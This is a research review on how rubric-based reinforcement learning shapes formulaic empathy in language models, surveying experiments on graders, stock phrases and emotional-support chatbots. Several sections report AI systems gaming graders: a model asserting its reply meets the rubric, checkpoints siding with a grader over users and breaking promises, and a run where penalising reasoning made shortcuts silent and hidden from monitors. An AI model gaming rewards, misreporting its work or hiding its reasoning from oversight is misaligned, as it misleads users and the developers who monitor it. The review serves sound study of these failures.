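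The strong grader did not solve the second problem. The three leading models picked the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but picked the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics is to blame. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good reply should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble, so a policy can earn credit by adding boilerplate.

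*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss more to adding up the criteria than to their content. Its experiment is the stronger evidence on cause because the researchers changed only how they combined the criteria and recovered about a third of the loss. About two-thirds remained, and rubrics that omitted things that mattered could still explain much of it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced grader error to study it under controlled conditions. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply had a certain feature, such as particular words, self-praise, or a blessing. They did this for medical conversations and for tasks that test whether a model follows instructions.

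In the medical conversations, the policy began exploiting the bonus for blessings within the first hundred steps. Its HealthBench score rose only from 42.8 to 43.2, while a policy trained without any planted bonus reached 47.4. In the instruction tasks, the policy never learned to exploit the same bonus, although the model wrote a blessing 99% of the time when asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that blessings were too rare in those tasks for training to reinforce them.

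The policy also exploited a feature sooner if that feature tended to appear in good replies. A kind wish might well accompany good medical advice, so training that rewards the advice also makes the wish more common, and the bonus for the wish then reinforces it. Self-praise appeared less often in good replies, and the policy took more than 400 steps to exploit it. This pattern comes from only six training runs. If it holds more widely, the phrases most likely to become stock phrases are those that good replies already contain.

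A model can also earn credit by saying that its reply is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a physics problem that required a derivation. It replied that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. After 600 training steps, a search for such language flagged 75% of the model's replies to science questions. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Saying "I hear you" in a conversation is similar, because the speaker claims to have listened without showing any sign of it.

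### Models trained for empathy and everyday conversation

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Ashish Sharma and colleagues published PARTNER, a system trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite messages on an online mental health support platform so that they are more empathic. Its reward combined measures of empathy, fluency, coherence and how specific the message was to the post it answered. A sentence that would suit any post therefore received a lower reward.

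RLVER, the 2025 system with a simulated user, trained on whole conversations rather than single messages. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so some of the gain may be skill at pleasing simulated users.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot trained with separate rewards for empathy and for sounding human. The researchers first tried using leading models to judge whether a line came from a person or a machine. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%, no better than chance. When the researchers used such a judge as the reward, the score kept rising while the model in training wrote strange lines that the judge wrongly classified as human.

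They then trained two judges of their own. One was given only the line being judged and was right 91% of the time, but the policy learned to write natural-sounding lines that made little sense in the conversation. The other was also given the preceding conversation. It was slightly less accurate on the same test (89%), but it was the only one that worked in training. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is evidently a poor guide to how well a grader will work when a policy is trained against it.

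For empathy, the reward was 1 if a grader judged the reply better than a mediocre reference answer and 0 otherwise. The grader had to infer from the conversation what the user needed, because a warm reply that one person likes may feel intrusive to another. A judge model preferred the finished chatbot's replies to those of the model it was trained from in 80% of comparisons, up from 35% before reinforcement learning. As with RLVER, no people in distress took part.

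Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give the clearest case of training that produced excessive politeness in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations. The grader compared each line with what the person actually said, and scored it for similar meaning and for including all the same information.

The scores rose steadily, but the lines became long and overly accommodating. The model repeated affirmations, restated details of the conversation and asked needless questions. It sometimes put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably because one of them might match. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. Letting the model reason before replying raised its score further and made its lines even less like what people say.

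Two people then compared 100 of the model's lines with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a line from either version trained against the grader. When Gandhi and colleagues instead trained the model to make the real human replies more probable, with no grader, the two people preferred its lines between 47% and 50% of the time, about the 50% expected of a model that writes just like a person.

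### Why a phrase that suits every conversation spreads

Good advice usually applies to only a few conversations, while "That sounds really hard" applies to nearly all in which someone has a problem. Suppose a policy trains on 1,000 conversations and the phrase earns credit in 900 of them. Advice about court deadlines earns the same credit each time but comes up in only five. Training then reinforces the phrase 900 times and the advice five times. If the developer replaces half of the conversations with ones on new topics, training may reinforce the advice only two or three times, but it still reinforces the phrase about 900 times.

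*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a general account of how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion.

Both works are mainly about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and then does it. Using a stock phrase doesn't require that reasoning, but like reward-seeking, it is a strategy that works almost everywhere, so the same prediction should apply to it. The call center equivalent is using the customer's name, which fits any call.

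Stock phrases should be especially likely in openings and closings, because a first sentence that validates the user's feelings and a last one that offers more help fit around almost any content. The experiments in this section did not count such sentences, and the planted blessings come closest to testing this. Counts of recurring templates in the output of released models are more direct evidence of how common they are.

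Varied training conversations can also discourage a stock phrase if the grader lowers the score when the phrase doesn't belong. Most of the Thistle calls gave the agent no reason to express sympathy. Training on a similar mix, with a penalty for unneeded sympathy, would encourage a policy to distinguish users who were upset from those who weren't. Without that penalty, training would do little to discourage the phrase where it isn't needed.

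### Remedies and their limits

A grader can compare each reply with a good reference answer instead of only checking a list, as the empathy reward for Echo-N1 did. However, the grader in the everyday conversation experiment also had a real human reply to compare with, and the policy still learned to exploit the grader. A reference helps only if the grader can tell whether a reply is as good as the reference, and that grader gave credit for including the right information without deducting enough for everything else.

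References are also harder to write for empathy than for medicine, because people want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether a reply was better than the reference for the particular user, rather than whether it was similar to the reference.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a reference answer with a rubric that changes as the policy changes during training. At each step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring reply with the reference. If the reply has earned credit by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Breaking this new rule reduces the whole reward to zero, much like a critical error on a human scorecard. If the judge finds no trick, it turns any real difference in quality between the two replies into a criterion.

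A policy trained this way kept improving against the reference answers for all 300 steps, while policies trained by the other methods compared did not. But the judge can only forbid a trick it detects. Obvious tricks, such as a reply that praises itself, should be easy to detect. A kind sentence that is fine once but tiresome in every conversation is harder, because the judge evaluates one conversation at a time. Li and colleagues also assume that the original rubric is reliable and that at least one valid reference answer exists.

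A judge can pick the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods on a model that investigates other models for hidden bad behavior. With individual scores, the investigator learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Comparisons were more robust, but the researchers also had to include models with nothing wrong with them to keep the investigator from raising too many false alarms. A developer training a model for emotional support could similarly include plenty of users who only want a quick answer.

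A model could first learn from good replies. Training on real human replies worked best in the everyday conversation experiment, and imitation also did well in the medical one. But a model that imitates ordinary conversation will learn ordinary sympathy, including its stock phrases. To do better, it would need examples from unusually good listeners, and the dispute over Crisis Text Line's data shows how hard it can be to use such examples responsibly.

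*OPD Before RL* uses a stronger model as a teacher. The smaller model writes its own replies, and the teacher, which can see the rubric, shows it word by word what the teacher would have been more likely to write next. The smaller model is then trained with reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, the search for language claiming that the reply was good flagged 1.7% of this model's replies, compared with 75% for the model that had first imitated finished answers. Warning the grader about such claims barely changed this model's score, from 0.894 to 0.889. Imitating finished answers before reinforcement learning is therefore not a reliable safeguard, even if imitation alone does well.

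A developer could stop training before the replies get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be checked without an outside grader. They showed the model being trained the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising partway through training, at about the point where the three leading models' scores for the model's replies peaked. The weak grader's own scores kept rising. But stopping early would have done little for the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. When the researchers repeated that training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

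The simplest remedy is to add a criterion that the reply should answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person. In the medical experiment, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with groups and failure clauses. Some improvement was almost certain, because the criterion closely resembles the physicians' own criteria. The grader also applied it unreliably. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the grader had failed on this criterion, and found about half of those verdicts unjustified.

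## How formulaic is the empathy of language models, and do people mind?

Language models in use today tend to comfort people with the same few moves in much the same order. People like these replies when they judge them one at a time, but it is less clear whether they would still like them after fifty.

### Ten ways to respond

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which divides caring replies into ten "tactics" that a reader can point to in the text. The next table gives invented examples of each, written for someone whose brother has stopped answering her messages.

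| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation (V) | "Anyone would be hurt by that." |
| Paraphrasing (P) | "So he hasn't written since March." |
| Advice (A) | "Try phoning him on his birthday." |
| Information (I) | "Long silences are common between siblings." |
| Empowerment (E) | "You're strong enough to handle this." |
| Reappraisal (R) | "His silence may have nothing to do with you." |
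| Questioning | "What happened the last time you spoke?" |
| Self-disclosure | "My sister did that to me once." |
| Assistance | "I'm here if you want to talk." |

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, wrote 303 replies to the same posts. Trained readers marked every tactic. The second study used 1,000 posts, the top-voted human comment on each, and 2,962 replies from newer versions of the three models. This time a language model marked the tactics. Together, the studies covered 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human ones.

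### One reply, step by step

If each tactic is a letter, a reply becomes a string such as XPVA. The researchers looked for a template that fits as many strings as possible, and the longest one they settled on was

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The brackets list the tactics allowed at each step. A plus sign means one or more of them in any order, and a question mark means the step is optional. A shorter reply also fits if it ends after the first `[AIP]+` or any later step.

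One Reddit user wrote about flying into a rage while playing a game, to the point of self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo's reply fits the template like this:

| Template | Words in the reply | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| `X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression |
| `[PV]+` | "you're experiencing this intense rage", "It's understandable to feel passionate" | Paraphrasing, validation |
| `[XE]?` | "it's concerning that" | Emotional expression |
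| `[AIP]+` | "it's leading to such extreme reactions" | Paraphrasing |
| `[VXER]+` | "It's great that" | Validation |
| `[AIP]+` | "you enjoy the game", then tips on time limits, breathing and exercise | Paraphrasing, advice, information |
| `[VXER]+` | "it's okay to lose" | Reappraisal |
| `[AIP]+` | "Talk to someone you trust", then a suggestion to see a therapist | Advice, information |

The template covers 81% of the tactics in this reply. The rest is a closing paragraph with lines like "You're not alone in this".

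The model's reply contains six numbered tips and no questions, although the user had mentioned self-harm. A 988 counselor would have had to ask about suicide. The model could have asked too, even though it was writing a single reply and would never have seen the answer.

### How models compare with people

| Who wrote the replies | Share that fit the template |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| People with psychology training | 40% |
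| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% |
| **Second study** | |
| Reddit commenters | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 60% |

When a model's reply fit the template, the template covered 81% to 92% of the reply's tactics on average. The second study is the fairer test because the researchers found the template by examining replies from the first.

The template allows many different orderings. Its two repeating blocks, `[AIP]+` and `[VXER]+`, together contain seven of the ten tactics, so any sequence of those seven can be split into alternating blocks. After the opening, a reply fits almost automatically unless it asks a question, shares a personal experience or offers help before the last block. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that models open in the same way and leave out the same things than that they follow a fixed order throughout.

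A model would have to invent a personal experience to share one, which affects the comparison with Reddit commenters, 68% of whom shared something about themselves. The comparison with the psychology-trained writers is more informative because only 17% of them did this, and the models still fit the template at least twice as often as those writers. The instructions also differed slightly, since the researchers asked the writers to reply as a close friend and the models as a "peer supporter".

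In the first study, questions appeared in 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama's and 1% of Qwen's. The single-reply format probably partly explains these low rates. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that in longer conversations, questions appeared in 25% to 34% of older models' turns, compared with 42% of people's.

Newer models have since replaced all six that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested. More recently, in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, comfort a simulated person in trouble. For each message, they found the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble and scored how much the two differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. The models averaged 0.18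 to 0.20, while a random sample of people averaged 0.44.

However, each model responded to each situation twenty times, while the human messages came from different people. One person who comforted twenty strangers about a lost job would probably repeat herself too. The comparison is a good guide to what happens when millions of people turn to the same model, but a weaker guide to what any one of them would notice.

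### People prefer the model's reply

Gueorguieva and colleagues also asked 500 people to rate the replies from their first study without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale of empathy, the human replies averaged 3.71 and the three models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20. This result is common, and they cite one review in which all 19 measured effects favored AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

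In one study, people rated ChatGPT's replies as more compassionate than those of crisis line volunteers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences and rated a human reply and a ChatGPT reply to each. In the third experiment, five trained volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto wrote the human replies. ChatGPT's replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the volunteers' scored 3.47.

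Labeling each reply as ChatGPT's or a volunteer's reduced ChatGPT's lead from 0.83 points to 0.38. Some raters may have reasoned that a program can't care, much as customers respond to whether an employee's friendliness seems genuine. Even so, most raters preferred the reply they knew came from ChatGPT.

These experiments don't show that ChatGPT would do better on a crisis line. The volunteers had trained for phone calls, in which they can ask a question and adapt to the answer, but in the experiments they wrote one message to someone who never replied. Raters thought the volunteers were just as compassionate as untrained people whom the researchers had picked for their kind replies. Either crisis training adds nothing to compassion, or one written message is a poor way to measure what it adds. The raters also weren't in distress themselves.

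### Can ratings of single replies detect repetition?

A template is hard to notice the first time. Each person in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study rated four to eight replies, and humans wrote about half of all the replies, so a typical rater saw two to four from models. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening sees that many in a few minutes. The ratings are good evidence about first impressions, but they could stay high even if regular users were tired of the template.

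Zhan and colleagues measured how often a tactic in one turn appeared again in the next, using 322 emotional conversations between people and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The models repeated a tactic 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for people giving support in 50 other conversations.

Longer replies contain more tactics, which makes repetition more likely by chance. But the researchers also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not contained it. The previous turn made a large difference for models and little for people. Some of the models' repetition may still have come from users who wanted advice every time.

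Users rated their experience after 69 of these conversations. They tended to be less willing to use the chatbot again when it had repeated its tactics more (a correlation of −0.29). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested eight such correlations and only this one was statistically significant.

Studies that follow users for weeks give mixed results:

- In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion chatbot called PAIR for two weeks. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Meanwhile, their opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, which adds up to roughly a third over two weeks. They may have been losing interest, or they may have learned how little the chatbot needed to know.
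- A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), tested AI that behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. People felt better at first, but the benefit shrank with repeated use and did not improve their emotional or social health.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, in which people had seven short chats with an older kind of chatbot over three weeks. They came to like it less and told it less about themselves.

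Early ratings of a chatbot may also reflect people's experience with other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people at first carried over impressions of their existing AI companions to a new one, and their views then changed from week to week.

None of these studies isolates the effect of templated replies, because a chatbot can also lose its appeal when the novelty wears off or when it forgets what the user said yesterday. Users' own comments are more direct evidence. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study, one participant picked "OK, I guess" whenever the chatbot asked about their mood and got the same reply every time. The participant found this boring and said it "makes me feel a bit lonely".

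Changing the wording may not be enough to prevent repetition. MYLO, a support program for young people that follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, can't repeat a question within 20 exchanges. Repetition was still the biggest problem its users reported in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, and one 17-year-old described "going in circles", because different questions had much the same meaning.

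A better test would give two groups of regular users the same model for several months, except that one group's version would be trained to vary its tactics. Zhan and colleagues have built such a version, but they tested it only on existing conversations because they were concerned about the ethics of asking people to share distressing experiences with an experimental chatbot.

### "I hear you"

Some professionals object to stock sympathy even when users like it. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed seven peer counselors for 18 months as they tried to get models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to conduct cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts. The counselors tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions, and three psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions.

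The researchers identified 15 ethical risks. One group, "deceptive empathy", covers phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand", which the researchers think create a false sense of connection. Another risk was rigidity. A model would label quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", and one psychologist complained of "oversimplified and irrelevant template advice".

The study shows what can go wrong but not how often, and it did not compare the models with human counselors. The models' rigidity may have come partly from the counselors, who instructed them to follow a particular therapy.

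Whether "I hear you" deceives users depends on what they take it to mean. Many people probably read it as a polite acknowledgment that the message arrived. "I've been through that too" would be worse because it is false on any reading. The three models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study never claimed a shared experience.

Other studies also report complaints about generic-sounding sympathy. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, experts who tried Replika and Wysa often called the chatbots' efforts at care "generic" or "superficial". In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, one user felt she was dealing with a professional, while another said ChatGPT wrote supportive words but couldn't understand how she really felt.

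There is less evidence on stock referrals. Gueorguieva and colleagues count "see a therapist" with all other advice and a link to a service with all other information, so their figures don't show how often models refer people elsewhere. One example is the reply about the game, which recommends a therapist or counselor in the last of its six tips but doesn't say how to find one.

### A developer removes a phrase

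User complaints about stock reassurance have led at least one developer to act. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model and admitted that the previous version could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). It said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." The technology site 9to5Mac noted that ChatGPT's formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

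OpenAI's example is a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model began its reply with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", though the user hadn't said anything about being broken. According to OpenAI, the new model leaves out that unhelpful statement and goes straight to the answer.

The new reply drops the sentence but still reassures the user. It opens by saying that many people struggle with dating there, and that this is not usually "because there's something wrong with them". Near the end it adds "Not a personal failure." Both replies also give a long numbered list and finish by asking the user for details. Judged by a search for the old phrase, the new reply would be a complete success, even though a count of tactics would show validation in both replies.

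One example chosen by OpenAI doesn't show how the model usually behaves. The company also doesn't explain how it made the change, so the announcement can't show where the phrase came from.

### Learning empathy from a model without sounding like one

Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that people may start to copy the template or expect it from each other. Kumar and colleagues tested part of this in their main experiment, in which 968 Americans each held three four-minute text chats with a model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between chats, participants got feedback from an AI coach, watched two short training videos, did both, or did neither.

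Another program scored the chats on three good habits (asking the person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding) and three bad ones (giving unwanted advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings). The coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the videos and 1.26 for both together. The benefit was less certain for individuals. Only 22% of those who had the coach alone improved by more than chance variation could explain, though just 3% of those who had no training did.

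GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored them, so the participants could have been learning to write what GPT-4o scores highly. To check this, the researchers asked 150 people to compare pairs of chats and pick the more empathic one. Their picks usually matched GPT-4o's when the two chats' scores were far apart. The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

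Coached participants did not start to sound alike. They copied one of the coach's suggested sentences in full in about 1% of chats, though they often borrowed fragments such as "it sounds like". Their messages were statistically significantly more similar to each other than those of untrained participants only when they had also watched the videos, and even then the difference was small. The opening of Gueorguieva and colleagues' template appeared in about one chat in eight and became no more common after coaching.

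That last result is less surprising given that the template relies heavily on advice, which the coach discouraged. About a quarter of the sentences in the coach's feedback warned against giving advice, and a fifth encouraged participants to ask for more detail. The coach therefore taught people an approach that models themselves seldom take when they write a single reply.

The result suggests that a company could use a model to train its agents and still let them sound like themselves. Kumar and colleagues' coach explained what a good reply should do and had participants write their own, whereas the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied supplied finished sentences.

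Good listeners may still resemble each other somewhat. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the human chats that scored in the top tenth were more alike than the others, even before training. The better crisis counselors in Althoff's study were less alike, but Althoff judged success by texters' own reports, while Kumar and colleagues used a program's scores.

### What causes the template?

A released model may use a template because graders rewarded stock phrases when they scored its responses against a rubric. But there are at least three other possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

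| Possible cause | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The template is already common before the model trains on any reward |
| People's preferences | It spreads when the model trains on which replies people like better, even without a checklist |
| The prompt | It becomes much rarer when the instructions change |
| A grader with a rubric | It spreads when the rubric gives credit for these tactics, and stops spreading when the developer removes those criteria |

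Imitation must explain some of the models' use of the template. Psychology-trained writers and the models used the same tactics most, and 40% of those writers' replies fit the template. A few of the writers may have secretly used AI, which would inflate that figure. But Reddit comments rarely fit the template, so a model that only imitated forum posts wouldn't use it this often. It would have to draw on something more like a counselor's writing, perhaps the example replies that developers pay people to write.

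People's preferences are also a plausible cause, because raters like these replies. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with a reward based on 36,000 pairs of counseling replies, each with one reply marked as better. Repetition of tactics from one turn to the next rose from 51% to 65% in one model and from 57% to 67% in the other. But the replies also became almost three times as long and used about 6.5 of the ten tactics instead of 4.6. A reply that used 6.5 tactics chosen at random would repeat about 65% of the previous reply's tactics, so length could explain the whole increase.

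Prompts also matter. When Zhan and colleagues told the same two models which tactics they had already used and asked for different ones, repetition fell to 40% in both, without any training. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave their models one short prompt asking for a single empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. A model limited to one reply may well include sympathy, advice and encouragement in it.

The timing is some evidence against rubrics as the original cause of the template. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2023 and 2024, before Gunjal and colleagues published their early version of rubric training, though companies may have used similar methods privately. The three models also used the same template despite coming from different developers, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar human text or similar taste among raters.

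Rewards can change how much a model varies its tactics. When Zhan and colleagues added a bonus for using different tactics from the previous turn, repetition fell from 57% to 42% in the larger model but stayed at 51% in the smaller one. A judge model also rated the larger model's empathy higher than before. A bonus for using many tactics within one reply backfired. Both models put nearly nine of the ten tactics into every reply and talked much more about themselves, presumably because self-disclosure also earned credit.

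To find out when the template became common in a released model, researchers would need copies of the model from each stage of its training. They could give every copy the same posts and prompts, hold the length of the replies constant and compare how often the template appears. If it became common during the stage that used a rubric, the developer could repeat that stage without the criteria for validation and advice. Outsiders can compare the copies only if the developer publishes them, and can repeat the stage only if it also publishes the rubric and the training data.

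## How does a trained model differ from a monitored worker?

A call center agent and a language model can both come to open with the same line for every upset customer, but scoring affects them differently. Some of the differences make a model more likely than an agent to use stock phrases, and others make it less likely.

### Scored on every reply, then on none

A coach at Thistle graded one or two of an agent's calls in every hundred, month after month. In reinforcement learning, the grader may score every reply the model writes, but the scoring ends when training does. After release, a model's conversations with users don't change it unless the developer uses them for more training.

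Scoring every reply strengthens whatever the rubric rewards. A call-center agent who skips a required phrase usually isn't penalized, while a model in training loses credit every time. If the rubric rewards sympathetic phrases, this makes formulaic replies more likely. But a developer can also deduct points for unneeded sympathy, which a coach can hardly do from five calls a month.

A model's habits last longer than an agent's once the scoring stops. An agent can change hers as soon as she thinks nobody is monitoring the call, and if a caller sighs at "I understand your frustration", she may hesitate to say it to the next one. A chatbot can drop the phrase for the rest of a conversation when a user complains, but it will probably use it again with the next user because the complaint has not changed the probabilities the model learned in training.

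### Habits without motives

Agents know the rules they work under. Some resent them and may recite a phrase they dislike as flatly as possible. Others break a rule for the caller's sake, like the Thistle agent who replaced the required closing question with his own words.

Training can make a phrase more common even though the model may never see the rubric. This happens, for example, when replies that end with the exact closing question score higher than replies that word it differently. A model that hasn't seen the rubric can't resent its rules, which removes one cause of lifeless recitation. But it also can't knowingly break a rule and lose points to help a customer, as an agent can. This second difference probably matters more when the rubric is bad, because that is when an agent's disobedience does the most good.

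### Models that side with the grader

Some models reason about what a grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. In one transcript they picked as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

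Such cases are usually hard to spot. When the grader rewards helpful replies, a model that aims at the score and a model that aims to help behave identically. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents. These described a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favor single quotation marks in computer code and the leadership double ones.
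2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. Whichever party's preference the copies followed was the one that mattered more to the model.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or taken them for a test.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against European Union law, which served as a control. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set two of these other parties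 against each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers a finished task |
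|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the belief in the first column had little effect. The belief in the second column made it keep the promise, even against the supposed wishes of the company's leaders. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result.

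Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right one. For the model trained to please users, however, it pointed slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to how that model was trained, but the method may be somewhat biased toward finding reward-seeking. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain why the result grew during training.

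The late checkpoint prioritized its grader, much as some of Cameron's operators prioritized the supervisor, but this evidence comes from coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders when coding but in ordinary chat rely on rough habits that satisfy users. They did not test whether a chatbot considers a grader when it comforts people.

A reward-seeking model could become more formulaic or less. It would drop "That sounds really hard" as soon as it believed that the grader disliked clichés, whereas a plain habit continues whether or not anyone rewards it. Under a good rubric, the model would look like an excellent listener. When it talks to users without a grader, however, Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing ties its behavior to what its developers intended. More varied training conversations might not help, because a model that predicts the grader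 correctly will score well in those too.

### Penalties can hide a shortcut

A call center supervisor can't read an agent's thoughts, but developers can read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This should make formulaic responses easier to catch. For example, the reasoning might show that a model added a referral only because graders tend to look for one.

The check works less well if training puts pressure on the reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain Google's approach to the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's researchers had looked at a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report:

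- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, as the signs did, the model would have taken 1,260 shortcuts in the same number of tasks at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while a developer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a great improvement.

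In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, as a call center agent does when she waits for the supervisor to stop listening. Mentions became rarer because they lost reward, while taking the shortcut could still earn it. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

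A penalty on stock phrases could have a similar effect. If the grader takes off points for "I hear you" but still gives credit for validation, training rewards the model for validating in other words. Formulaic validation would then be just as common but harder to detect. OpenAI's rewritten reply about dating, which kept the reassurance but dropped the old phrase, may be an example.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which is harder to disguise than its words. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of this activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

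### Do models surface act?

A model doesn't tire with repetition, so tiredness can't explain its stock phrases as it might explain an exhausted worker's. But a worker who is sick of a phrase may also stop using it, and a model has no such limit.

Surface and deep acting both involve a feeling and a display. Nobody knows whether models feel anything, but researchers can look for something inside a model that has the same role as the feeling. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. From the model's internal activity on these stories, they calculated a pattern typical of each emotion, called an emotion vector. They could then measure how active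 a vector was in other conversations, or strengthen or weaken it, which they call steering.

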